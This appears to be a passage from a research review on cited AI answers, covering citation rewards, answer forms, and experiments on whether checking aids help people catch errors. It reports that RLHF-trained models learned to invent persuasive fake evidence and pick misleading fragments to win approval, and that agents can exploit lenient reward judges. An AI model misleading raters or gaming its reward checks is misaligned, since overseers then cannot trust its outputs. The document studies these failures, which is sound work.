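Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, measured the trade-off for cited answers by switching rewards on and off. They first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. They then scored its answers in three ways, adding 0.2 for each success and subtracting 0.2 for each failure:

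- whether the answer contains each key fact in a reference list
- whether the cited passages support each sentence
- whether each citation helps to support its sentence

The model wrote several candidates for each next sentence, the software kept those with the highest total reward, and the model trained on the resulting answers. Huang and colleagues repeated this once with only the correctness reward and once with only the two citation rewards. The table shows the results on three ALCE datasets, with citation F1 calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall. Correctness is the percentage of reference facts or list entries that the answer includes.

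| Dataset and reward | Correctness | Citation F1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, correctness only | 41.3 | 57.1 | 56 |
| ASQA, both | 40.2 | 76.3 | 51 |
| ASQA, citations only | 39.8 | 77.5 | 56 |
| QAMPARI, correctness only | 23.1 | 16.4 | 15 |
| QAMPARI, both | 17.5 | 21.1 | 11 |
| QAMPARI, citations only | 12.6 | 20.9 | 11 |
| ELI5, correctness only | 13.6 | 42.2 | 88 |
| ELI5, both | 11.9 | 58.8 | 83 |
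| ELI5, citations only | 11.2 | 60.6 | 84 |

On ASQA's ambiguous factual questions, adding the citation rewards lowered correctness by about one point and raised citation F1 by 19 points, a trade-off most designers would accept. Correctness fell more on ELI5, which asks for explanations (13%), and on QAMPARI, which asks for lists (24%). Rewarding citations alone was a poor design for QAMPARI, since using both rewards gave better correctness and citation F1.

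Some of the lost correctness may not matter much to a reader. The correctness measure counts how many expected facts an answer includes, so a longer answer has more chances to score, and the model trained only for correctness wrote the longest answers on all three datasets. On QAMPARI, adding the citation rewards shortened the lists but raised the share of correct entries from 18.1% to 20.7%.

Missing evidence also contributed. The passages retrieved for ELI5 contained only about 9% of the reference claims, yet the model trained for correctness alone produced 13.6%. By this measure, at least a third of its correct claims came from memory rather than the passages. A model that must cite has to omit such claims or state them without support, so better retrieval might shrink this part of the trade-off.

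Whether this training seems to reduce correctness also depends on the comparison. Huang and colleagues trained their best model on all three datasets together and added reinforcement learning. Compared with the model that only imitated ChatGPT, its correctness rose from 35.6 to 40.1 on ASQA and fell by about half a point on each of the other two. Citation F1 rose on all three, including from 47.6 to 60.5 on ELI5. Average correctness across the three datasets rose by about one point, so the loss of correctness from the citation rewards shows up mainly in comparison with a model trained for correctness alone.

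The citation gains may be partly an artefact of the scoring. The researchers used ALCE's scoring functions both to reward the model and to test it, so the model could have learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Results on ExpertQA, a separate set of specialist questions, are somewhat reassuring. The share of sentences supported by citations rose from 51% to 66%, although software still judged the support, and the share of claims that were factual stayed at about 84%. The answers also became 14% shorter, though the total number of supported sentences still rose by about a tenth. When the researchers read a sample of answers from all three ALCE datasets, they found that training had made the model copy more from its sources. Writing less and copying more are two of the shortcuts that Pham and colleagues predicted.

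### Better citations without a reward

*VeriCite*, by contrast, improves citations without training the model that writes the answers. A separate model checks whether the passages support each statement in the draft, and the system discards the statements that fail. A final prompt then merges the remaining draft with the extracted evidence.

The table compares this method with an ordinary prompt that asks for citations. The figures are averages over four datasets, weighted by the number of questions.

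| Model | Correctness, prompt | Correctness, VeriCite | Citation F1, prompt | Citation F1, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 44.4 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 | 23.8 | 50.0 | 57.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.8 | 28.2 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 27.7 | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.6 | 30.6 | 47.2 | 57.6 |

On average, citations improved by 6 to 12 points and correctness hardly changed. On ELI5, however, correctness fell for all five models, from a mean of 13.6 to 11.8. Huang and colleagues' model lost the same proportion there, 13%, when they added citation rewards. Because the two methods are quite different, the similar losses suggest that requiring answers to be supported caused the drop more than the training did.

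The checking step doesn't always remove correct content. Without it, Llama-3-8B's citation F1 on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while correctness stayed at 41.6. This comparison has the same weakness as Huang and colleagues' tests, because *VeriCite* filters statements with TRUE, which ALCE also uses for scoring.

Training on preferences between cited answers did not always improve citations either. In the same experiments, APO, one such method, had a lower average citation F1 than the ordinary prompt for all five models. With Gemma-2-9B, it raised correctness from 23.2 to 27.4 but lowered citation F1 from 50.0 to 33.7.

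### Citation rewards for search agents

More recently, researchers have used citation rewards to train search agents, models that run many searches before answering, partly because they expect the rewards to improve the answers. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that an agent rewarded only for its final answer can succeed by luck or by using only a few of the clues in a question, so training reinforces habits that fail on other questions. The paper adds a reward for covering all the parts of the question, supporting them with citations and connecting the evidence to the answer.

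*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a judge model to score whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. For the question about the coup in the Congolese capital, an agent would have to cite both the document that identifies Kinshasa and the one that reports the coup. Since an agent could satisfy this rule by citing everything it retrieved, the judge also applies a penalty of up to 1 for irrelevant citations. The reward for complete evidence has a weight of 3, compared with 2 for the reward based on whether the agent answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. The heavier weight gives the agent useful feedback even when it rarely finds the right answer, but it makes any flaw in the citation judge more harmful to training.

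Other designs leave gaps that an agent could exploit. *DR Tulu* joins all the snippets cited for a claim and has the judge assess whether the combined text is relevant, so an irrelevant snippet can escape a penalty if it appears beside a relevant one. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the citation reward is 0.6 times the average citation F1 plus 0.4 times a format score. Perfectly formatted citations that support none of the claims would still receive 0.4. Its judge also gives full marks when the snippet supports "most information" in a statement, so one false detail in a long sentence may not lower the reward.

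These gaps matter more in training than in testing, because a lenient reward can teach a model to produce whatever the judge overlooks, while a lenient test just inflates the score somewhat.

### Learning to win approval

People overlook things too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the general method behind WebGPT and GopherCite.

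In the main experiment, a Llama-2-7B model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. They then gave 35 experienced readers the passage, the question, the model's argument and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming version, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

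| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passing two simple programming tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Carelessness can't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

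The readers' comments and the model's arguments show how evidence contributed. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was persuasive. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader agreed because of the statistics. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong answer, which caused trouble even for readers who checked them against the text.

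Wen and colleagues also trained the model with true correctness as the reward. It then gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the damage came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Kirchner and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded their prover only for the verifier's approval. With weak verifiers, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it found wrong solutions that the verifier approved. Larger verifiers that had trained on earlier rounds of such solutions resisted this exploitation for the whole run.

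The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had too little time to read the whole passage, and the model was small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems or to experts who take their time. But people often rely on citations, as these readers relied on the arguments, because they have no time to read the sources. Software that permits only exact quotations, as GopherCite's did, would block the invented statistics but not the selective fragments. Menick and colleagues suggested training a second model to look for quotations that count against a claim, so that a rater would see the evidence the first model had left out.

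## Human ratings of answers that stay close to or move away from their sources

In 2024, Worledge and colleagues tested whether checkable answers are less useful by asking people to use and check the same answers, which ranged from plain extracts to free synthesis. As the answers moved further from their sources, people found them more useful, but the citations supported less of the text and each sentence took longer to check. For some answer designs, these losses in verifiability were much smaller than the study's headline figures.

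### Search engines and chatbots

The researchers first surveyed 200 people, split evenly among four generations from Gen Z to baby boomers. They asked which tool each person would use for a personal medical issue, a tax return, a friendly trivia game and explaining a complicated science topic to a niece in third grade. People who had used both search engines and chatbots generally preferred search engines for high-stakes questions and chatbots for research-heavy tasks with lower stakes. They valued search engines because they were reliable, offered a variety of sources and showed where an answer came from, and chatbots because they were convenient and gave personalized answers.

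The survey also offered a hybrid option, such as Perplexity, but the researchers left those choices out of the results because few people had used one. The survey therefore can't show whether a chatbot with good citations would satisfy people who now use a search engine for medical or tax questions.

### One question in five forms

The main study treats lists of search results and uncited chatbot answers as the two ends of a range. Of the five forms of answer, the extracted answer, a list of passages, is closest to the sources. The other four are the quoted, paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers introduced earlier. The table shows how each form would answer the question of whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. As before, *u* is a sentence in the answer and *Q* is the set of quotations cited for it.

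| Form | Relation to the quotations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted | *u* is *Q* | Passages about the films and their directors |
| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, in the source's words | Four quotations, which name the directors and call one Argentine and the other British |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u*, in new words | The same information reworded |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | No, one director was Argentine and the other is British |
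| Abstractive | *Q* implies only the cited part of *u* | The same conclusion, perhaps with an uncited fact about the films |

The three middle rows summarize answers from the paper, and the other two follow from the definitions. The paper's answers only approximate those definitions. The paraphrase describes the directors' work in Argentine and British cinema, which is weaker than stating their nationalities. The entailed answer leaves out the one quotation that calls the first director Argentine, much as models in Buchmann and Gurevych's experiment left out the document about Kinshasa.

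An abstractive answer can help when the quotations leave out the information the question asks for. For a question about who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, the quoted answer included the fact that "she" had a recurring role but not her name. The abstractive version added the name, Elaine Stritch.

### Producing and rating the answers

The study used 480 queries of four types: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and consumers' medical questions.

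For each query, GPT-4 wrote ten drafts of a quoted answer, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote this draft in the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive forms without seeing the source passages again. A further prompt matched each new sentence to quotations from the draft.

This procedure gave every form the same evidence, so differences between the forms come mainly from the writing. But it also tied every form to the draft, so if the draft missed the answer, the paraphrased and entailed versions usually could not recover it. A model that could synthesize freely from whole documents might have written answers that were more useful but harder to check.

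The last two of the seven systems were GPT-4 + Vertex and the public version of Google's Gemini in August and September 2024. In GPT-4 + Vertex, GPT-4 answered from memory, and a Google service then searched for supporting passages. Gemini's citations came from its "Double-check response" feature, which gave each sentence at most one citation.

The researchers recruited 31 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and trained and screened them. Only 14 took part in the later round that covered the citations of GPT-4 + Vertex and Gemini. The raters made their judgments in this order:

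1. They read the answer without its citation markers and rated its fluency and perceived utility from 1 to 3.
2. They saw one sentence with its sources and decided whether the sources supported everything in it, which gives citation coverage. A timer recorded how long this took.
3. They marked which citations supported at least one claim in the sentence, which gives citation precision.

The researchers divided each rater's times by that rater's average time for quoted sentences to account for differences in reading speed. No rater checked citations for the same query in two forms.

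Raters usually saw a highlighted quotation inside a passage of about 1,000 characters, whatever the form of the answer. The study therefore varied the answers while keeping passage length roughly constant, whereas Wang and colleagues did the reverse.

### What counted as useful

Perceived utility rose by as much as 200% from the extracted answers to the most abstractive ones. An average on a 1-to-3 scale can rise that much only by going from 1 to 3, so the percentage probably refers to a rescaled score and shouldn't be read as a tripling of usefulness.

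About three-quarters of the quoted answers in the samples that Worledge and colleagues examined for faults had received the top mark for utility, which is better than the headline result suggests. When a quoted answer did not receive the top mark, its entailed version did 90% of the time and its paraphrased version did 65% of the time.

The rating scale also favoured short answers. The top mark was for a response that was "concise" and seemed satisfying, while the bottom mark included responses with too many irrelevant details. Extracted answers averaged 236 words and entailed answers 33, so the scale penalised extracts almost by definition. Someone exploring an unfamiliar subject might prefer the longer text.

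The ratings also don't measure whether answers were correct, because the raters may have lacked the knowledge to tell. Hiding the citation markers did prevent the citations from influencing these ratings. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of people's choices between answers from search-connected models, found that irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Experts on scientific questions seem to behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices researchers made between cited answers. An answer's chance of being chosen fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the number of citations, and rose by 1.8 points for each standard deviation increase in the variety of sources. These estimates controlled for the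 answers' length and content. Neither set of preferences shows whether people had checked the citations.

### How much support was lost

Coverage fell by as much as 50% between the extracted answers and GPT-4 + Vertex, but most of this drop came from the last few systems. The table gives the average answer length and the average number of citations per cited sentence. Its last two columns are percentages of all sentences, calculated from the study's counts of coverage failures.

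| System | Words | Citations | Fully supported | Partly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% | 7% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% | 10% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 + Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 43% | 12% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17% | 9% |

The remaining sentences had no citation or only irrelevant ones. The researchers' own average for Gemini is slightly lower, at 15.0%, and covers only sentences that needed a citation.

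Coverage was about five percentage points lower for entailed answers than for quoted ones. It dropped again for abstractive answers, partly because the researchers had told GPT-4 to add information to them. The largest drop came with GPT-4 + Vertex, which wrote from memory and added citations afterwards. Its answers were about as long as the entailed ones, so the method of citing probably mattered more than the amount of synthesis.

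Quoted and entailed answers also failed in different ways. When a quoted sentence lacked support, it usually had no citation, which a reader can easily see. Sentences with a relevant citation that supported only part of the claim were about four times as common in entailed answers as in quoted ones. A reader has to compare these sentences with their sources to notice the problem.

### Time to check a sentence or a whole answer

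Raters took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and about three times as long to check a sentence from GPT-4 + Vertex. Sentences without full support took longer to check, but times still rose with abstraction among fully supported sentences. The number of citations explains some of the difference, since cited sentences from GPT-4 + Vertex had over two and a half times as many citations as quoted sentences. It can't explain all of it, because Gemini gave only one citation per sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than the entailed ones.

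Quotation saved raters time because the software had matched every quotation to its source and the instructions told raters that they could trust the wording. Without that guarantee, a reader also has to compare the words with the source, as with the inexact quotations that Yeginbergen and colleagues got from prompting alone.

Even an exact quotation can mislead. One answer about property rights in India quoted a statement that appeared in its source only as an option in an exam question. The researchers confirmed only three such cases among the 1,383 citations in quoted answers.

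The time per sentence also overstates how much longer it takes to check a whole answer that isn't quoted. The quoted answers contained 1,381 sentences and the entailed ones 776, so an entailed sentence could take up to 78% longer to check without increasing the time for the whole answer. When Worledge and colleagues timed whole answers, the entailed and abstractive ones took about as long as the quoted ones or longer. Quotation is therefore a clearer advantage for someone checking one important sentence than for someone checking everything. This comparison included only answers with a citation for every sentence, which may have been the easiest to check.

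The time a rater takes to verify an answer doesn't show whether the rater judged it correctly. A rater who quickly accepted an unsupported sentence would make that form of answer look easy to check. Some judgments were doubtful. When the researchers reviewed 16 citations that raters had marked as irrelevant in quoted answers, they agreed with only three of the marks.

### A deployed system that could have done better

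The entailed answers were about as fluent and useful as Gemini's, had far better coverage and took less time to check. Gemini was therefore not on the trade-off frontier for these measures. Missing citations accounted for 84% of Gemini's unsupported sentences.

The comparison leaves out other things that matter to a company, such as speed and cost. The experimental method needed several model calls per answer, and the researchers say it was too slow and expensive to deploy. For the Wikipedia and medical questions, it also had passages known to contain the answer. On the two types of query that required a web search, it declined to answer 44 of 300 queries, while Gemini declined 13. The results show that citations could be better without making answers less useful, but they don't show that Google could have achieved this at the same speed and cost.

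### Choosing the evidence before writing

Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% for all forms based on the quoted draft, while GPT-4 + Vertex and Gemini scored significantly lower. In Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of search engines, answers that people found more useful tended to have less precise citations. Choosing the quotations before writing largely avoided this tradeoff.

Searching for citations after writing often produced passages that shared keywords with a sentence but did not support it. In one case, GPT-4 + Vertex wrote about the purpose of plain English and cited a page on how the International Organization for Standardization writes its own documents. Entailed answers had fewer precision errors, most of which came from claims more specific than the source.

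The method of choosing evidence first comes from Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*. It has three steps:

1. The model selects relevant fragments from the documents.
2. It arranges them in groups, one for each sentence it will write.
3. It writes each sentence from its group of fragments, taking the earlier sentences into account.

The fragments then serve as citations. Slobodkin and colleagues tested a version that combines the last two steps in one prompt. They compared it with an ALCE-style prompt that made the same model, Gemini, cite whole documents. They also timed how long people took to check the results.

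| Task and citations | Cited text per sentence | Sentences fully supported | Time to check | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, whole documents | 844 tokens | 89.3% | 47 seconds | not rated |
| Summaries, chosen fragments | 75 tokens | 79.9% | 22 seconds | not rated |
| Long answers, whole documents | 2,153 tokens | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 4.7 |
| Long answers, chosen fragments | 48 tokens | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 4.5 |

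For long answers, the fragments improved support and cut checking time by 41%, with only a small drop in helpfulness. For summaries, they cut checking time by more than half, but support fell by nine points. Checking time fell much less than the amount of cited text, which shrank 11-fold for summaries and 45-fold for long answers. People probably skim long documents, and even with a short citation they need time to compare the claim with the evidence.

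Some of the lost support would be easy to restore by citing a little more of the source. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were usually in the same source sentence as the cited fragment or the one next to it. Extending the fragments to full sentences raised the automatic support score.

The method also depends on a capable model. When Slobodkin and colleagues trained a much smaller model to follow the same steps, software judged only 45% to 64% of its sentences to be supported. Even with Gemini, the method was slower and used more computing power than writing the answer directly.

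### The best form for each task

Paraphrasing a quotation without shortening it or drawing a conclusion from it often had little benefit. Raters found paraphrased answers no more useful than quoted ones for the medical questions and the questions that combined Wikipedia facts. The paraphrases were more fluent, but they were slightly longer and each sentence took longer to check. A designer who cares mainly about usefulness and verifiability would have little reason to prefer paraphrases to quotations for these tasks.

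Entailed answers were more useful than quoted ones in both tasks, but for different reasons. Of the quoted answers that missed the top utility rating, 53% of those to Wikipedia questions listed the relevant facts without drawing the conclusion, and 80% of those to medical questions were too long. One quoted answer about how often to test blood sugar contained nine quotations, several of them on how to use a test strip. The entailed version reduced these to four sentences.

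Paraphrasing did help with explanations for children. The quoted answers' main fault was unsuitable language, such as "bicameral" and "synodical" in an account of how the Episcopal Church governs itself. The paraphrase replaced these words, and the entailed answer simplified the account further.

Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotations for a lawyer searching case documents, where the source wording is already suitable and errors have serious consequences. They recommend abstractive answers for brainstorming. The hardest cases are tasks such as simplifying medical records for patients, which need both rewriting and reliable checking. Worledge and colleagues suggest paraphrased or entailed answers for these tasks but say that no form yet provides enough of both. They also propose mixing forms within an answer, with quotations for the most important claims and synthesis for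 the rest.

Most systems don't offer this choice. Schreieder and colleagues surveyed the field and found six ways of presenting evidence, including quotation. They describe in-line citations as the default.

### Tests with newer models

No later study appears to have repeated the whole design, which combined usefulness ratings and timed checks for each form of answer. Several studies from 2026 test parts of it with newer models.

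*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested extracted answers to clinical questions. A model picked numbered lines from hospital guidelines, and the software printed them unchanged. Three clinicians, all co-authors, rated 96 answers from GPT-OSS-120B. They rated 95.8% relevant and 62.5% "just right" in completeness. They found no major omissions, but 29% of the answers included unnecessary material.

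Another prompt asked the model for the smallest safe set of sentences. This cut the average answer from 109 words to 45, but 16.7% of those answers had a major omission. Shortening an answer can remove important content even when the model rewrites nothing. Line selection also worked less well on long documents. With national guidelines averaging about 5,200 words, GPT-5 mini selected 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28.

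In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 synthetic clinical questions in ordinary prose, with an exact quotation for every claim. Most models attached an exact quotation to over 90% of their claims, but the share of fully supported claims ranged from 13% to 78%. Claude Opus 5 quoted a source for 98.0% of its claims but fully supported 37.1%. In one case, it wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start.

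These figures are not directly comparable with the 85% coverage of the entailed answers from 2024, because raters in that study could use the whole passage around a quotation, while the judge model in this one saw only the quotation. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for the missing details in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. The model had usually read the evidence but quoted too little of it. Most models supported their claims better when explicitly asked for quotations that covered every point. The study had no human ratings of usefulness or checking time.

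Usefulness and verifiability also rose together in a comparison of complete systems. Feng, Patel and colleagues (*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 2026) asked 149 physicians to compare answers from OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool, with those from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence came first on clinical utility, verifiability and three other measures, with win rates 25 to 39 percentage points above its loss rates.

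The verifiability result is weak evidence about actual checking. The physicians gave their impressions, and the researchers did not time or score any checks. The researchers also randomly assigned two physicians to judge the text alone for every one who also saw citations. Agreement on verifiability was barely above chance, with a weighted kappa of 9%. OpenEvidence had emailed the survey, and the main set of questions came from its users.

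## Experiments on whether checking aids help people catch errors

Feng and colleagues did not test whether the physicians would have noticed a wrong answer, although catching errors is the main benefit that designs for human checkers are meant to provide. Researchers test for this by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept. In several such experiments, people with an aid worked faster or felt more confident but accepted more wrong answers. They did better when the aid showed text from a source than when it showed more of the model's own writing.

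### Highlights that link an answer to the question

A chain of thought is a solution that a model writes out step by step. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, added coloured highlights to make such solutions easier to check. Their method, highlighted chain of thought, works like this:

1. The model repeats the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts, the phrases without which nobody could answer it.
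2. It writes its solution and puts the matching tag around each place that uses one of those facts.
3. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the solution back to the question.

The highlights point to facts in the question, not to outside documents. But some questions include a passage to read, and a highlighted phrase in that passage works much like a very short citation.

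Highlighting made the models more accurate. The researchers tested up to five models on 22 sets of questions, with eight worked examples in each prompt. For comparison, they used ordinary chains of thought and the same examples without tags. Average accuracy rose by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on arithmetic, logic, reading and long or very difficult questions. It rose by about nine points on three sets of altered puzzles and mathematics problems, which are easy to get wrong if you skim the question. (The paper's figure is 11.4, but one of the averages behind it doesn't match the scores it summarizes.)

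One of these puzzles starts with a permanently infertile pair of lions, and the solver must work out how many pairs there will be after 13 months. A small Qwen model that was trained on ordinary solutions did not account for the infertility and answered 8,192. A copy that was trained on highlighted solutions answered one pair.

Part of the gain from highlighting comes from repeating the question. In a test of two Gemini models on 17 sets of questions, accuracy averaged 85.4% with an ordinary chain of thought, 85.9% when the model repeated the question without tags, and 87.2% with highlights. Comparing the last two conditions controls for most of the extra text, so the result supports the argument that finding the evidence first can improve an answer.

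Even inaccurate links helped the models, though. When the researchers moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, models did 2.1 points worse than with proper highlighting but 1.2 points better than with an ordinary chain of thought. The format also makes answers longer because the model repeats the question, which took up about 62% of its output on average across five sets of long questions.

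### Faster checking, fewer errors caught

Nguyen and colleagues then asked 63 students to judge whether solutions were right. They chose 60 right and 60 wrong highlighted solutions, half to arithmetic problems and half to questions about a passage, and made a copy of each without the highlights. Each student judged ten solutions in one of the two formats, with up to two minutes for each and no outside help or scratch paper.

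| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers judged right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With highlights, students were about a quarter faster and accepted more of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 28% to 45%. They became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 51 percentage points to 39.

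The harm is more certain than the benefit. The students' scores varied widely and each group had only about 30 people, so chance could easily explain the gain of 5.7 points on right answers. The loss of 17.4 points on wrong answers is less likely to be due to chance. However, the researchers recorded "incorrect" whenever a student ran out of time. If students in the slower group ran out of time more often, this would have raised their scores on wrong answers and lowered their scores on right ones, so the time limit may account for part of both differences.

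The mistakes the students missed suggest how highlights mislead. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two, did not highlight a third at the end of the passage, and answered "two". In another case, the model copied the numbers correctly but left out the last subtraction. Highlights show where a number came from, so a reader who sees that each highlighted number is right may stop looking for a missing fact or step.

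### When highlights improve overall judgement

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because models are right more often than they are wrong. If *a* is the share of the model's answers that are right, the percentage of answers that people judge correctly is:

- without highlights: 78.8*a* + 72.2(1 − *a*)
- with highlights: 84.5*a* + 54.8(1 − *a*)

The difference is 5.7*a* − 17.4(1 − *a*), which is zero when *a* is about 0.75. Highlights therefore improve overall judgement only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

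When the model is right 90% of the time, highlights raise the share of answers people judge correctly from 78.2% to 81.5%, but they also raise the share of wrong answers people accept from about 28% to 45%. Out of 1,000 answers, people with highlights would reject about 51 fewer right ones and accept about 17 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the highlights do more harm than good.

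Overall judgement is also a poor measure of checking. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer without reading it judges 90% of them correctly, which is higher than the estimates for both groups of students. By this measure, not checking is the best policy whenever the model is right more than about 78% of the time.

The calculation so far holds the model's accuracy constant, but highlighting also made models more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues included this improvement when they applied the formula to 17 sets of questions, and estimated an average gain of 3.3 points in overall judgement. The estimated gain was negative for all five models on SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations that the models answered correctly only 47% to 72% of the time.

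Highlighting was meant to help people check answers, but they did worse at catching errors with it, and the improvement in the models' accuracy was too small to compensate. On four arithmetic sets, highlighting reduced the models' average error rate from about 12.5% to 9.8%. If readers accepted wrong answers at the same rates as the students, the number they accepted would still rise from 35 to 44 per thousand answers. To keep that number at 35, the model would have to make almost 40% fewer mistakes with highlighting than without it.

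### Full articles, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids in a task closer to checking a grounded answer. They recruited 162 people online and asked them to review details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. Each person judged 15 details, of which about 30% were wrong. The researchers had a model invent the wrong ones, for instance by moving a Scottish study to Alberta, Canada. Each group of 54 people had one aid:

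- **Full article:** the original PDF, which they could search.
- **Passages:** the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, according to a standard keyword search method.
- **Explanation:** a text in which GPT-OSS-20B, the model that had produced the answers, justified the answer.

| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
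| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, so they are approximate.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given explanations caught only about half as many errors as the others. They were just as confident in their judgements, and they trusted the system that produced the answers more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people given the full article and 4.3 for those given passages.

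By the same break-even calculation, these estimates imply that people would judge answers better overall with explanations than with passages if more than about 74% of the answers were right, and better than with the full article if more than about 82% were. With explanations, they would still miss most of the wrong answers.

Passages worked much better. With passages, people took more than a quarter less time than with the full article and caught at least as many errors. But they also rejected more of the correct answers, perhaps because the three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm them.

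The explanations had an unusual disadvantage because the researchers prompted the model to justify the answer whether or not it was right. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when they mistake a one-sided argument for an independent check. A model that argued both for and against the answer might have misled them less.

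The errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones. An invented location contradicts the article outright, whereas a model's own mistake may be one unsupported detail in an otherwise accurate sentence, such as the week when a pregnant patient should start taking aspirin. The participants were also not professional reviewers, and they might have checked more carefully if they had needed the data for their own work.

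### Links to sources on difficult questions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) let people decide whether to look at the evidence. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got it right. An assistant called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong.

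The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and took the links from Perplexity. Each answer appeared either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, links to three relevant web pages, or both. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

| | Answer alone | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
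| Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Links helped people whether Theta was right or wrong. An explanation alone helped when Theta was right and hurt when it was wrong, much like the highlights. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit when Theta was wrong. But over-reliance was very high without links, and people with links still accepted 68% of Theta's wrong answers. Their average confidence on those questions was also higher than without any aid, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9.

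People opened at least one link for only 26% of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Across all questions, they also took about twice as long, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Opening links may not have caused the difference in accuracy, because the people who opened them may have been more careful in general.

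Even people who opened a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links led to whole web pages, so a reader still had to find the relevant sentence and notice that it contradicted Theta. More exact citations might have helped, but the researchers didn't test them.

The questions also make people seem more over-reliant than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. With no aid, people agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than with its right ones. Participants also could not run their own searches, which would have given them another way to find mistakes.

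### Trust in citations that nobody opens

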